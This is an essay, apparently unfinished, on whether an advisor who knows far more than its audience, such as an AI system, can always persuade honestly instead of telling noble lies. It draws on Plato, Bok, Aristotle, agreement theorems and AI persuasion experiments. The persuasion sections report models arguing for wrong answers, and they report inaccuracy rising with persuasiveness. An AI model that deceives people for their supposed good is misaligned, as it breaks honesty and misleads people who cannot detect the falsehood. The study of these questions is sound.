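# Whether an advisor who knows far more than its audience can always persuade honestly instead of deceiving

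## The claim that a lie for the public good was necessary

A noble lie is a falsehood that someone knowingly tells a population for its own good or for the common good. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which the founders of an ideal city tell its citizens a false story about where they came from. Another example is an official playing down an epidemic to keep people calm.

People who defend such lies usually offer the excuse that the truth would not have worked. This is fairly easy to believe when a minister has patchy data and ten minutes on television. It is harder to believe of an advisor, meaning a speaker, human or machine, who knows far more about the subject than the audience and means them well, because such an advisor can presumably explain more, answer more objections and find better evidence. A highly capable AI system would be the extreme case. Could such an advisor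 ever truthfully claim that only a lie would work?

### Plato's tale and Plato's medicine

By the end of the third book of the *Republic*, Socrates has chosen his city's rulers through years of tests. He then asks how the founders might contrive "one noble lie" that would persuade the rulers themselves if possible, and otherwise the rest of the city. The founders will tell the citizens that their whole upbringing was a kind of dream, and that the earth was really forming them and their weapons underground before giving birth to them. They should therefore defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers. The founders will also say that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually take after their parents, but not always, so the rulers must send a son with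 brass in him down to the workshops without pity and promote a farmer's child who has gold. The tale also includes an oracle's warning that the city will fall when a man of iron or brass guards it.

Socrates is embarrassed by the story and hardly knows where to find the audacity to tell it. When he asks Glaucon whether people could be made to believe it, Glaucon answers that the first generation never will, though their sons and later descendants might. Socrates accepts this, since even then the story would make people care more for the city and each other. So in Plato's own account the noble lie would fail with its first audience, and Socrates does not argue that honest means would fail too. Shortly afterwards he worries that the soldiers might turn on the citizens, and to prevent this he relies on a good education, common meals and a ban on private property. None of these needs a falsehood,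 although he justifies the ban partly by saying again that the soldiers have divine gold in their souls.

Earlier in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates give a general justification for useful lies. Socrates distinguishes falsehood in the soul (being wrong about reality, which everybody hates) from falsehood in words, which is sometimes useful. It is useful against enemies, in fables about a past that nobody knows, and as a medicine for friends who are about to do something wrong out of madness or folly. Socrates adds that only physicians should handle medicine. The rulers may therefore lie for the benefit of the city, if anybody may, but a private citizen who lies to them does something at least as bad as a patient who misleads his doctor. Baima (2017), in *Republic 382A–D*, calls Socrates' attitude to falsehood puzzling given his commitment to truth, and finds its most disturbing use later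 in the dialogue, where the rulers secretly rig a lottery for sexual partners.

The comparison with drugs is only partly apt. A patient normally knows that the doctor is giving him a drug and can refuse it or ask about alternatives, whereas a lie works only on people who do not know it is a lie.

The same passage contains a short argument that bears more directly on a speaker of great knowledge. Socrates says that a god would have no reason to lie, because he knows the past and needs no fables about it, has no enemies to fear, and has no fools or madmen among his friends. An advisor with great knowledge would not need the fables either, and might have less reason to fear enemies. But its knowledge would not remove the third reason to lie, because an advisor to a whole population cannot exclude fools from its audience.

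### Lying, deceiving and persuading honestly

In *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (2006) defines a lie as a statement that is meant to mislead and that the speaker believes is false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. The paper *Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers doubt that a lie requires an intention to deceive. The dispute does not matter here, because anyone who tells a noble lie intends to deceive.

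Deceit is broader than lying because it includes anything people say or do in order to mislead, even if every word is true. Robert Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, describes a doctor who walks in looking cheerful and tells a patient that the test results will arrive tomorrow. The final results will, but the doctor has already seen preliminary ones, and they are bad. Silence is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) holds that nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. Bok agrees that keeping a secret need not mislead anyone, but she thinks a physician who keeps a patient from learning about their cancer deceives as surely as a liar does.

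These distinctions matter because an advisor could stop lying and still deceive people with selected facts and a cheerful manner. Honest persuasion excludes both, because it means changing someone's belief in ways that the speaker believes are accurate and not misleading. The speaker does not have to tell everyone everything, and can still be brief, use good examples, show warmth and choose a good moment to speak.

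### Necessity is a comparison

The necessity condition holds that a lie for a good end is excusable only if no honest course would reach that end. Bok makes it the first of three steps for anyone considering a lie. The person looks for honest ways to achieve the same aim, then sets out the moral reasons for and against the lie, and then asks how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons. Her book *Lying* (1978) is stricter in tone. *The Truth, the Partial Truth, Something Like the Truth*, an essay on honesty among Mormon leaders, quotes at length a passage in which she rules out even a life-saving lie if the liar knew of a true statement that would also have saved the life.

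Whether a lie meets that wording depends on what the liar knew. A frightened person who can think of nothing true to say has some excuse in ignorance. An advisor who knows a great deal will be aware of many more truthful statements that might work, and so has less excuse. Older versions of the condition are looser. In a passage reproduced by the website Jewish Law, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought common sense would allow a lie to an invalid if it "seemed the only way" to conceal facts that might cause a dangerous shock. That version could excuse someone who had not looked very hard for an alternative.

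Immanuel Kant thought the condition too permissive, because he allowed no lies at all. David Nyberg, who wrote *The Varnished Truth*, thinks it too strict. He questions whether we must refrain from lying to a violent criminal merely because some truthful alternative may exist. His example is a good one, but a violent criminal is an enemy, and the condition has more force when the speaker claims to be serving the people deceived. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can drop the condition and ask only which course does more good on balance. Santa Clara University's account of the ethics of lying points out that they must then estimate the consequences correctly before they act.

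Someone who pleads necessity is claiming both that every honest course would fail and that the lie would succeed. The second claim often goes unexamined. The lie is pointless if it would fail too, and gratuitous if an honest course would also work. Suppose a lie would work seven times in ten and the best honest course six times in ten. The lie is then somewhat more effective but not necessary, and the liar has to weigh one extra success in ten attempts against any harm the lie does.

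Bok observes that liars tend to overestimate both their own good will and their chances of escaping detection, and that they weigh each lie as an isolated case, leaving out the risks to their own character and credibility, to their profession, and to trust in general. One of her examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which reached the United States in the middle of a war. Many newspapers repeated official assurances that people who washed their hands and took other sensible precautions had nothing to fear. As the deaths mounted, citizens found no guidance in the press and grew increasingly sceptical of official statements. This is a single episode, and much of it was silence and censorship rather than lying, so it cannot show that lies to the public generally fail. But it does illustrate how events can publicly contradict a reassuring lie, which is easy to overlook when planning one.

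The other half of the test is that every honest course must fail, and explanation is only one of them. If a town's well contains arsenic, which nobody can taste, an advisor who knows this has at least three honest courses. The first is explanation, which means telling people how arsenic gets from rock into water and what it does to a body over years, so that they can see for themselves why the claim holds. The second is testimony, which means asking them to believe the claim on the advisor's word. The third is to offer something they can check, such as a test kit or a sample sent to a laboratory that the townspeople choose. The objection that "they would never have followed the chemistry" applies only to explanation, so it doesn't show that testimony or checking would have failed.

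Which courses fail also depends on the advisor's aim. If the aim is understanding, only explanation will work, since a person can trust the advisor, or watch the test strip change colour, and still not know why the water is dangerous. If the aim is belief, any of the three courses might work. If the aim is action, the advisor may not even need belief, because a household that thinks the warning is probably wrong may still switch to rainwater if it is free.

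A lie can get people to take the first action an advisor wants but misdirect the next one. If the advisor announced that a sheep had drowned in the well, people would stop drinking from it at once, but they would start again after somebody cleaned it out. A lie seems entirely unsuited to helping people understand, although Lepoutre (2025) argues in *Educational Falsehoods* that experts can sometimes teach the public through undisclosed falsehoods, which are statements they know to be inaccurate but don't mark as such.

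Plato's tale aims to make citizens act for the city, or at least care about it and one another. The alternatives to the lie therefore include every truthful way of making people care about their city, and there are plenty of those. Honesty fails automatically only if someone redescribes the aim as getting people to believe the story of the metals, and then the lie is necessary because of how the aim was described.

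### Two old views of knowledge and persuasion

People in classical Athens already disputed whether knowledge helps a speaker persuade. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts to Socrates that he has often visited the sick with his brother or other doctors. When a patient refused medicine or surgery and the doctor could not persuade him, Gorgias did so using only rhetoric. He adds that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for the post of city physician. Socrates then gets him to concede that this holds only before a crowd, that is, before people who do not know about medicine. It follows that the ignorant find a man without knowledge more convincing than a man who has it, and that the orator needs no grasp of the facts, only a way of seeming to know them. Socrates had earlier remarked that nobody could teach so large a gathering such important matters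 in a short time.

These examples are weaker evidence against the honest advisor than they seem. Gorgias describes one man who knows medicine and another who knows how to talk. He doesn't say that he lied to the patients at the bedside, and the treatment he talked them into was the doctor's own. The contest for the post of physician is between an orator without medical knowledge and a doctor who can't speak well, so it doesn't show how someone with both skills would fare while keeping to the truth.

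Aristotle is more hopeful in *Rhetoric*, where he holds that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers have themselves to blame. He writes that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in." On this view, an advisor who says that the truth would not have worked has usually argued it badly.

But Aristotle soon makes an exception for audiences that even the most exact knowledge does not make easy to convince. Arguing from knowledge means instructing, and some people cannot be instructed. He later adds that a public audience cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. He recommends a different kind of honest argument, which starts from notions everybody already holds and keeps the steps few by leaving out whatever the listeners can supply. For example, to show that Dorieus won a contest for a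 crown, it is enough to say that he won at Olympia, since everyone knows the prize there is a crown. The speaker's evident good character also persuades, perhaps more than anything else. Aristotle wants speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question, but only so that they can see the facts clearly and answer opponents who argue unfairly, "for we must not make people believe what is wrong."

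Aristotle also compares rhetoric to medicine, but not in the way the *Republic* does. He says the job of rhetoric is to come as near to persuading as the circumstances allow, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. If this is right, some honest attempts will fail through no fault of the speaker. That raises the question of whether a lie would have worked any better on the same listeners, which Aristotle does not address.

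### "Always" and "almost always"

The claim that a sufficiently knowledgeable advisor can always persuade honestly is universal, so one sound counterexample refutes it. Taken literally, it is false, because nobody can persuade a person who refuses to listen. But that case gives no reason to lie, since a lie would not reach that person either. The claim worth arguing about is that whenever a lie would achieve a good aim, some honest course open to the advisor would achieve it too. A counterexample to this narrower claim needs an advisor who really does know more and means well, an aim that is not defined in terms of the falsehood, an audience that explanation, testimony and offers of something to check would all fail to persuade, and a lie that would work on that same audience for as long as the aim requires. Many familiar stories about necessary lies show only that one explanation, given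 once, did not convince. Still, "always" covers every audience and every emergency, and it would be surprising if no case met these conditions.

The weaker claim, that honest persuasion would almost always work as well as lying, can be true despite a few counterexamples, and it matters a great deal in practice. Suppose an advisor is tempted to lie on 1,000 occasions and a lie is necessary on exactly one of them. Suppose the advisor always recognises that one but wrongly judges a lie necessary in one per cent of the others. It will then tell about eleven lies, about ten of them needless. If the error rate were a tenth of a per cent, about half of its lies would still be needless.

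The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever cases in which a lie is necessary are rarer than cases in which the advisor wrongly believes one is. A better-informed advisor should make fewer such mistakes about the world, but it is much less clear that knowing more corrects the tendency Bok describes, in which people considering a lie overrate their own good intentions. The audience cannot tell the one necessary lie from the ten others, since it does not know that anyone has lied to it.

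## Why greater knowledge should make honest explanation easier

In 1780 the Berlin Academy, prompted by Frederick the Great, offered a prize for the best essay on whether it is useful to deceive the people. It split the prize between an essay that answered yes and one that answered no. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet also answered no, in an essay published in 1790. He thought a falsehood that seems useful is usually making up for another error or a bad law, and that it is better to correct the original fault than to add a second one. He believed in education, and later drew up a plan for public schooling throughout France.

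Condorcet's case for honesty depends on schooling, which is slow, and a minister who faces a panic this week can't wait for a generation of well-taught citizens. Glaucon, in Plato's Republic, expected the noble lie to take about as long to be believed. An advisor with very great knowledge would teach faster. If it could teach each citizen the relevant point in an afternoon, defenders of the lie would lose one of their most common reasons for thinking that honesty cannot work.

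### What a better explainer could do

In the town with arsenic in its well, a human toxicologist would probably give everybody the same talk. An advisor with time for everyone could start by asking what each person already believes. One man thinks that clear water is clean, and he only needs to learn that dissolved arsenic is invisible. His neighbour knows that already, but her grandmother drank from the well until she was ninety, so she needs to see how one long life fits with a raised risk. A third person thinks the council invented the story to sell piped water. He won't be persuaded by toxicology, but he might accept a test of the water by a laboratory he chooses.

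Listeners differ in their inferential distance, the number of steps or concepts they lack before a claim can make sense. A public talk has to cover every listener's gaps, which makes it too long for most of the audience, and it may still omit the one step that somebody needed.

A knowledgeable advisor can also choose better evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1 per cent of people, and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease only to about one per cent. How much further tests add depends on how their errors are related, which the patient may be unable to know. By the same arithmetic, three positive results raise the probability to about 50 per cent if the tests err independently, but it stays at about one per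 cent if the second and third tests always repeat the first one's errors. An advisor who knew how the errors were related could show a sceptic three informative results and leave out thirty redundant ones.

The advisor could also keep answering objections patiently and try new analogies when earlier ones failed. Human experts often give up after several failed attempts.

So the more an advisor knows, the harder it should be to claim that deception was necessary. A small exception is that learning more can take away an argument, because an honest speaker can rely only on what they believe is accurate. For example, a parent who learns that cold air doesn't cause colds can no longer honestly use that claim to get a child into a coat. But people who discover that an argument is bad often discover a better one at the same time.

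A more serious difficulty is that all these skills would improve lies too. A liar can say anything an honest speaker can, as well as false things, so with a listener who suspects nothing, the liar's best option is always at least as effective as the best honest one. The strongest case for honesty is therefore that the difference shrinks until it hardly matters. If honest persuasion succeeds with 98 listeners in 100, lying can win over at most two more. Experiments can measure the difference for existing AI systems, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect the success rate of honest persuasion to be high.

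### Two honest people cannot agree to disagree

The theory concerns Bayesians, people who start with a probability for every possible state of the world (their prior) and revise these probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Two Bayesians have a common prior if they would hold the same probabilities whenever they had the same information. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest Bayesians with a common prior must assign the same probability to a claim if each knows the other's probability for it, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has, because the other's opinion is evidence too.

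Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* illustrates how odd Aumann's agreement theorem is. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90 per cent. In ordinary life, she might hope that he goes up to 10 or 15 out of respect for her. Under Aumann's conditions, she should expect him to go up to 90, on average. He might end up at 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows. If Alice already knows everything Bob knows, her one message should move him to exactly 90. An advisor who knew far more than its audience would often be close to knowing everything its audience knows.

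Usually each person knows something the other doesn't, so they have to talk. Alice announces her probability, Bob revises his and announces it, Alice revises hers, and so on. Aaronson proved that the two will agree to within ε, except with probability δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, if they want to be within 0.1 of each other with at most a 0.1 chance of failing, 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages are enough. He had originally suspected that agreement might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest and rational people still disagree.

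The proof uses the square of each person's estimate, averaged over all the states of the world that the common prior allows. Extra information never lowers this average. As long as Alice and Bob still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message leaves the recipient with an average more than δε² above the sender's. The recipient then replies, and the same thing happens in the other direction, so the average rises with each message. Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

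This bound does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know. The subject could be the safety of one well or the whole of climate science, and 1,000 messages would still be enough. The figure assumes that each message is an exact number. Aaronson also analysed a version in which Alice and Bob send only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an onlooker who had heard the conversation would expect. The limit he proved there is 3,072 times larger, about three million messages, though he did not try to reduce it. In both versions, agreeing to within 0.01 instead of 0.1 multiplies the limit by a hundred.

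Alice tells Bob her opinion, and he believes that she holds it. She never gives him a reason, so her messages are testimony rather than explanation. Bob could end up with an excellent estimate without knowing why it is right. The theorem therefore helps an advisor who wants an audience to hold accurate beliefs or act on them, but not one who wants it to understand.

### Where the assumptions give way

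Aaronson himself thinks the weak point is the assumption of a common prior, which he calls "fundamentally misguided". He writes that Sunday school partly sets five-year-olds' priors over possible religions, rather than leading them to update a shared prior.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) allows a human and an AI to start from different priors. They can still reach agreement, but the number of messages that guarantees it is now on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. A question that turns on 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ possible states, which is over a billion, so the first term is far larger than the second. This guarantee covers the worst case, and many conversations might be far shorter. Still, the most encouraging feature of Aaronson's result, that the complexity of the subject makes no difference, depends heavily on a common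 prior.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) recovers short conversations in a different way, by replacing the assumptions of perfect rationality and a common prior with a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. The paper's slightly stronger version requires each party's forecasts to be right on average given both the forecast itself and the other party's last reply. In its main example, a doctor and a computer model discuss one patient after another and later learn how each patient fared. If both meet the condition and the run of patients is long enough, they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients.

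Collina and colleagues also narrow a gap in Aaronson's result. People can agree without being right, and Aaronson notes that two people who ignored all their evidence and both said "one half" would agree before exchanging a word. He could prove little about what happens when a shared prior is far from reality. Collina and colleagues score the predictions against actual outcomes and show that the agreed predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, and that accuracy improves more in longer conversations.

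Collina and colleagues give a method for making any model meet the calibration condition, but they have no such method for the doctor, who must meet it too. The guarantee also covers a long series of cases with known outcomes, and a government warning its citizens about a new kind of epidemic has no such series.

A further assumption is that both parties are honest and that each knows the other is. An advisor who is willing to tell a few noble lies undermines this, because when she says 90 per cent, Bob can no longer be sure that 90 is her real estimate.

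The listener must also be able to do the calculations. Aaronson showed that people with limited computing power could imitate ideal Bayesians in a number of steps that does not depend on how much they know. But the number of steps grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already a billion when ε = δ = 0.1, and he concedes that the procedure is not practical. Nayebi adds noise to the messages between limited agents and finds that the time they need also grows exponentially. The advisor's computing power is little help, because Bob has to revise his own beliefs. He could let the advisor do the calculations, but then he would have to trust the advisor again.

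Nobody has shown that real audiences meet the conditions of these theorems, so a defender of noble lies might object to basing a policy on them, which seems fair. But the defender often also relies on the theoretical claim that the subject is too complicated for ordinary people to reach the right view honestly. Aaronson's result shows that complexity alone does not imply this, so the defender ought to say what other obstacle is present.

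### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some direct evidence on whether people can learn what a superhuman system knows comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns that distinguish the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did.

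They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve chess puzzles built around three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. The players received no explanation of the concepts beyond the moves.

All four improved, together solving 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Out of 12 puzzles, the first went from 0 correct to 5, the second from 4 to 7, and the third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

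Four players is a tiny sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They also mention that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters also studied material chosen for being teachable, since the test with the other network had eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the figure doesn't mean that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

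One puzzle illustrates this knowledge. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. A decent club player can follow this once someone points it out. It is much harder to explain what the puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept, and Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions may not capture it. Even so, the grandmaster who studied that concept improved from none right out of four to two out of four.

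### A machine's proof and its human readers

A more recent case comes from mathematics, and it ended with a real explanation. In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials which implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on a large class of problems, namely yes-or-no questions about random data. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to many on-off switches, whose reading always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture was that if the reading varies appreciably and each wired group of switches is small, then at least one switch has an appreciable effect on the reading, however many switches there are.

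According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case in August, then read the proof and sent comments. By the time Aaronson discussed the result on 8 November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), human experts had understood it and the four researchers had written an exposition.

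So specialists could understand a discovery that had eluded them for well over a decade once they had it in front of them. This is weaker evidence that AI systems explain well, since the readers were about as well prepared as anyone and wrote the exposition themselves. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He said openly that he believed it because Lean had checked it and experts had gone through it. Those are good enough reasons for most people who want to know whether the conjecture is true.

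However, first impressions of OpenAI's mathematical proofs show that a system can know how to prove something and still explain it terribly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate. Aaronson wrote the next day in his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on that conjecture for much of her career, and she found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Melissa Lee of Monash University, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, reported that a senior colleague found another of the papers unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

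### Does the expert's blind spot grow?

Human experts have the same trouble. For her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs while others tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to identify about half the songs. The listeners identified 3 out of 120. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described this "curse of knowledge" in 1989. In their experiments, people who had seen companies' actual earnings could not fully set them aside when predicting what less informed people would forecast. Trading in a market roughly halved the error.

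More knowledge can make explanation harder. Pamela Hinds found in 1999 that experts were worse than people of intermediate skill at predicting how long novices would take to complete a task with a mobile phone. Reminding the experts of the difficulties beginners face did little to help. If this pattern held beyond human levels of expertise, an advisor that knew vastly more than people do might be a worse teacher than any human expert.

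*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the figure fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to how well it plays. This suggests that the best reasons for a move may not be stored in a form that anyone could simply read out. However, the study compares parts of one network, not weaker players with stronger ones, and it does not show how hard it would be to translate the network's reasons into human terms.

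Still, the curse of knowledge comes from knowing too little about the listener, and learning more about a subject doesn't have to mean knowing less about the listener. Human experts have mostly forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, but the AlphaZero researchers could still test a beginner because they had kept earlier versions of the program. To check whether a concept was teachable, they took a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested whether it improved on new ones. This version was an imperfect model of a human pupil, since all 13 concepts passed the test but the grandmasters improved on only eight.

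Asking the actual listener is probably a better remedy. The tappers would have discovered their mistake as soon as somebody guessed the wrong song. When Moshkovitz could not follow a construction in the Unique Games paper, she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the construction was supposed to achieve, and Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. She is an expert and knew what to ask, but a beginner often doesn't. The advisor would then have to find the missing step itself, perhaps by asking the listener to explain the point back and noticing where the explanation goes wrong.

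## Whether AI persuades better with truth or with falsehood

If lying to unsuspecting listeners always works at least as well as honesty, the necessity condition depends on how much better it works. A researcher could measure this by having an AI system argue for a true conclusion to one group using only accurate claims, letting the same system lie to a second group in support of that conclusion, and comparing how far each group's views moved toward it.

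Researchers have rarely compared accurate and false arguments for the same conclusion. More often they have a system argue for the true answer with some people and for the false answer with others, which measures whether it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. But a defender of noble lies may want the public to believe something true, for example that a well is dangerous, and doubt only that accurate reasons will convince them.

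### True answers against false answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued by chat for one of the two options. Quiz takers picked Claude's option 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, succeeded 85 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively. These gaps exaggerate the advantage of truth, because some quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without help.

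*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases in which participants initially disagreed with the AI. The questions were puzzles with two possible answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The AI persuaded 81 per cent of these participants when it argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Almost all of that difference came from people who had been confident. It was about 17 percentage points among those who were 90 per cent sure of their first answer, but about one point among those who were 50 per cent sure. People who are unsure about a subject have the most use for an advisor, and in this study they were nearly as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice.

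In the same experiments, human persuaders made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they were defending the right answer. Some invented facts, for instance that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity. Jones and colleagues could not tell whether these were mistakes or embellishments. OpenAI's GPT-5 made false statements in only 4.8 per cent of such conversations, mostly by getting a detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument. On the last question of the session, GPT-5 persuaded 78 per cent of the people it correctly disagreed with, while the humans persuaded 65 per cent. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long, so its accuracy can't explain the whole difference. But the human persuaders seem to have made things up partly because they didn't know enough physics.

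One contrary finding is that misleading statements by the AI were associated with success, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answer was true. Most of these statements came from conversations in which the AI was defending a wrong answer, and the people and models that classified the statements often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

### Persuasion by the number of claims

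*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI persuades. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to increase it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

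Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Some well-known techniques did worse than this simple instruction, including moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

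Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, mattered most. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to persuade with information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also tried a method in which a second model picks, from a dozen or more draft replies, the one it predicts will persuade best. In openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The 500 conversations that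 the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 for all conversations. They contained about 22 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall.

Those averages don't show that highly effective persuasion needs falsehoods, because the most persuasive conversations also contained over three times as many accurate claims as ordinary ones (about 15, compared with fewer than five). Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an effect of the falsehoods themselves and found none. When they told a large model to use fabricated information, it became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a weak test, since the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conditions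 with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Among models that the researchers gave the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. These larger models are probably the study's closest match to an advisor who simply knows more. But larger models are not always more accurate, because companies train their own models in different ways. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a much older and presumably much smaller model.

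### Champion debaters and listeners who could not spot errors

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of earlier AI systems and found no significant overall difference between their persuasiveness and that of people. Newer systems do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, comparing several leading models with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

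The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, the AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

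The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its estimated lead over the debaters, who had by then practised against it, fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Slower and shorter replies could matter for other reasons, but when the researchers analysed the number of words and the number of claims together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

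Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants seemed almost unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with the participant's sense that it had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

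This is worrying because a liar in a text chat had little reason to fear that listeners would detect the lie. But it is less useful for excusing a noble lie. If a false claim persuades no better than an accurate one, a speaker who has another relevant accurate claim gains nothing by inventing a false one.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include something the listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without following the reasons in it. The AI would then be persuading through something closer to testimony than explanation, even if every claim was accurate. The researchers mainly measured opinions and donations, so little can be inferred from their results about how well people understood the issues afterwards.

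The effects had also mostly faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An advisor who needs a population to hold a belief for years, as the founders of Plato's city do, would have to do much more than talk to everybody once. The researchers didn't assign accurate arguments to some conversations and inaccurate ones to others, so the results don't show whether beliefs that rest on falsehoods fade faster.

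### Conspiracy theories with and without permission to lie

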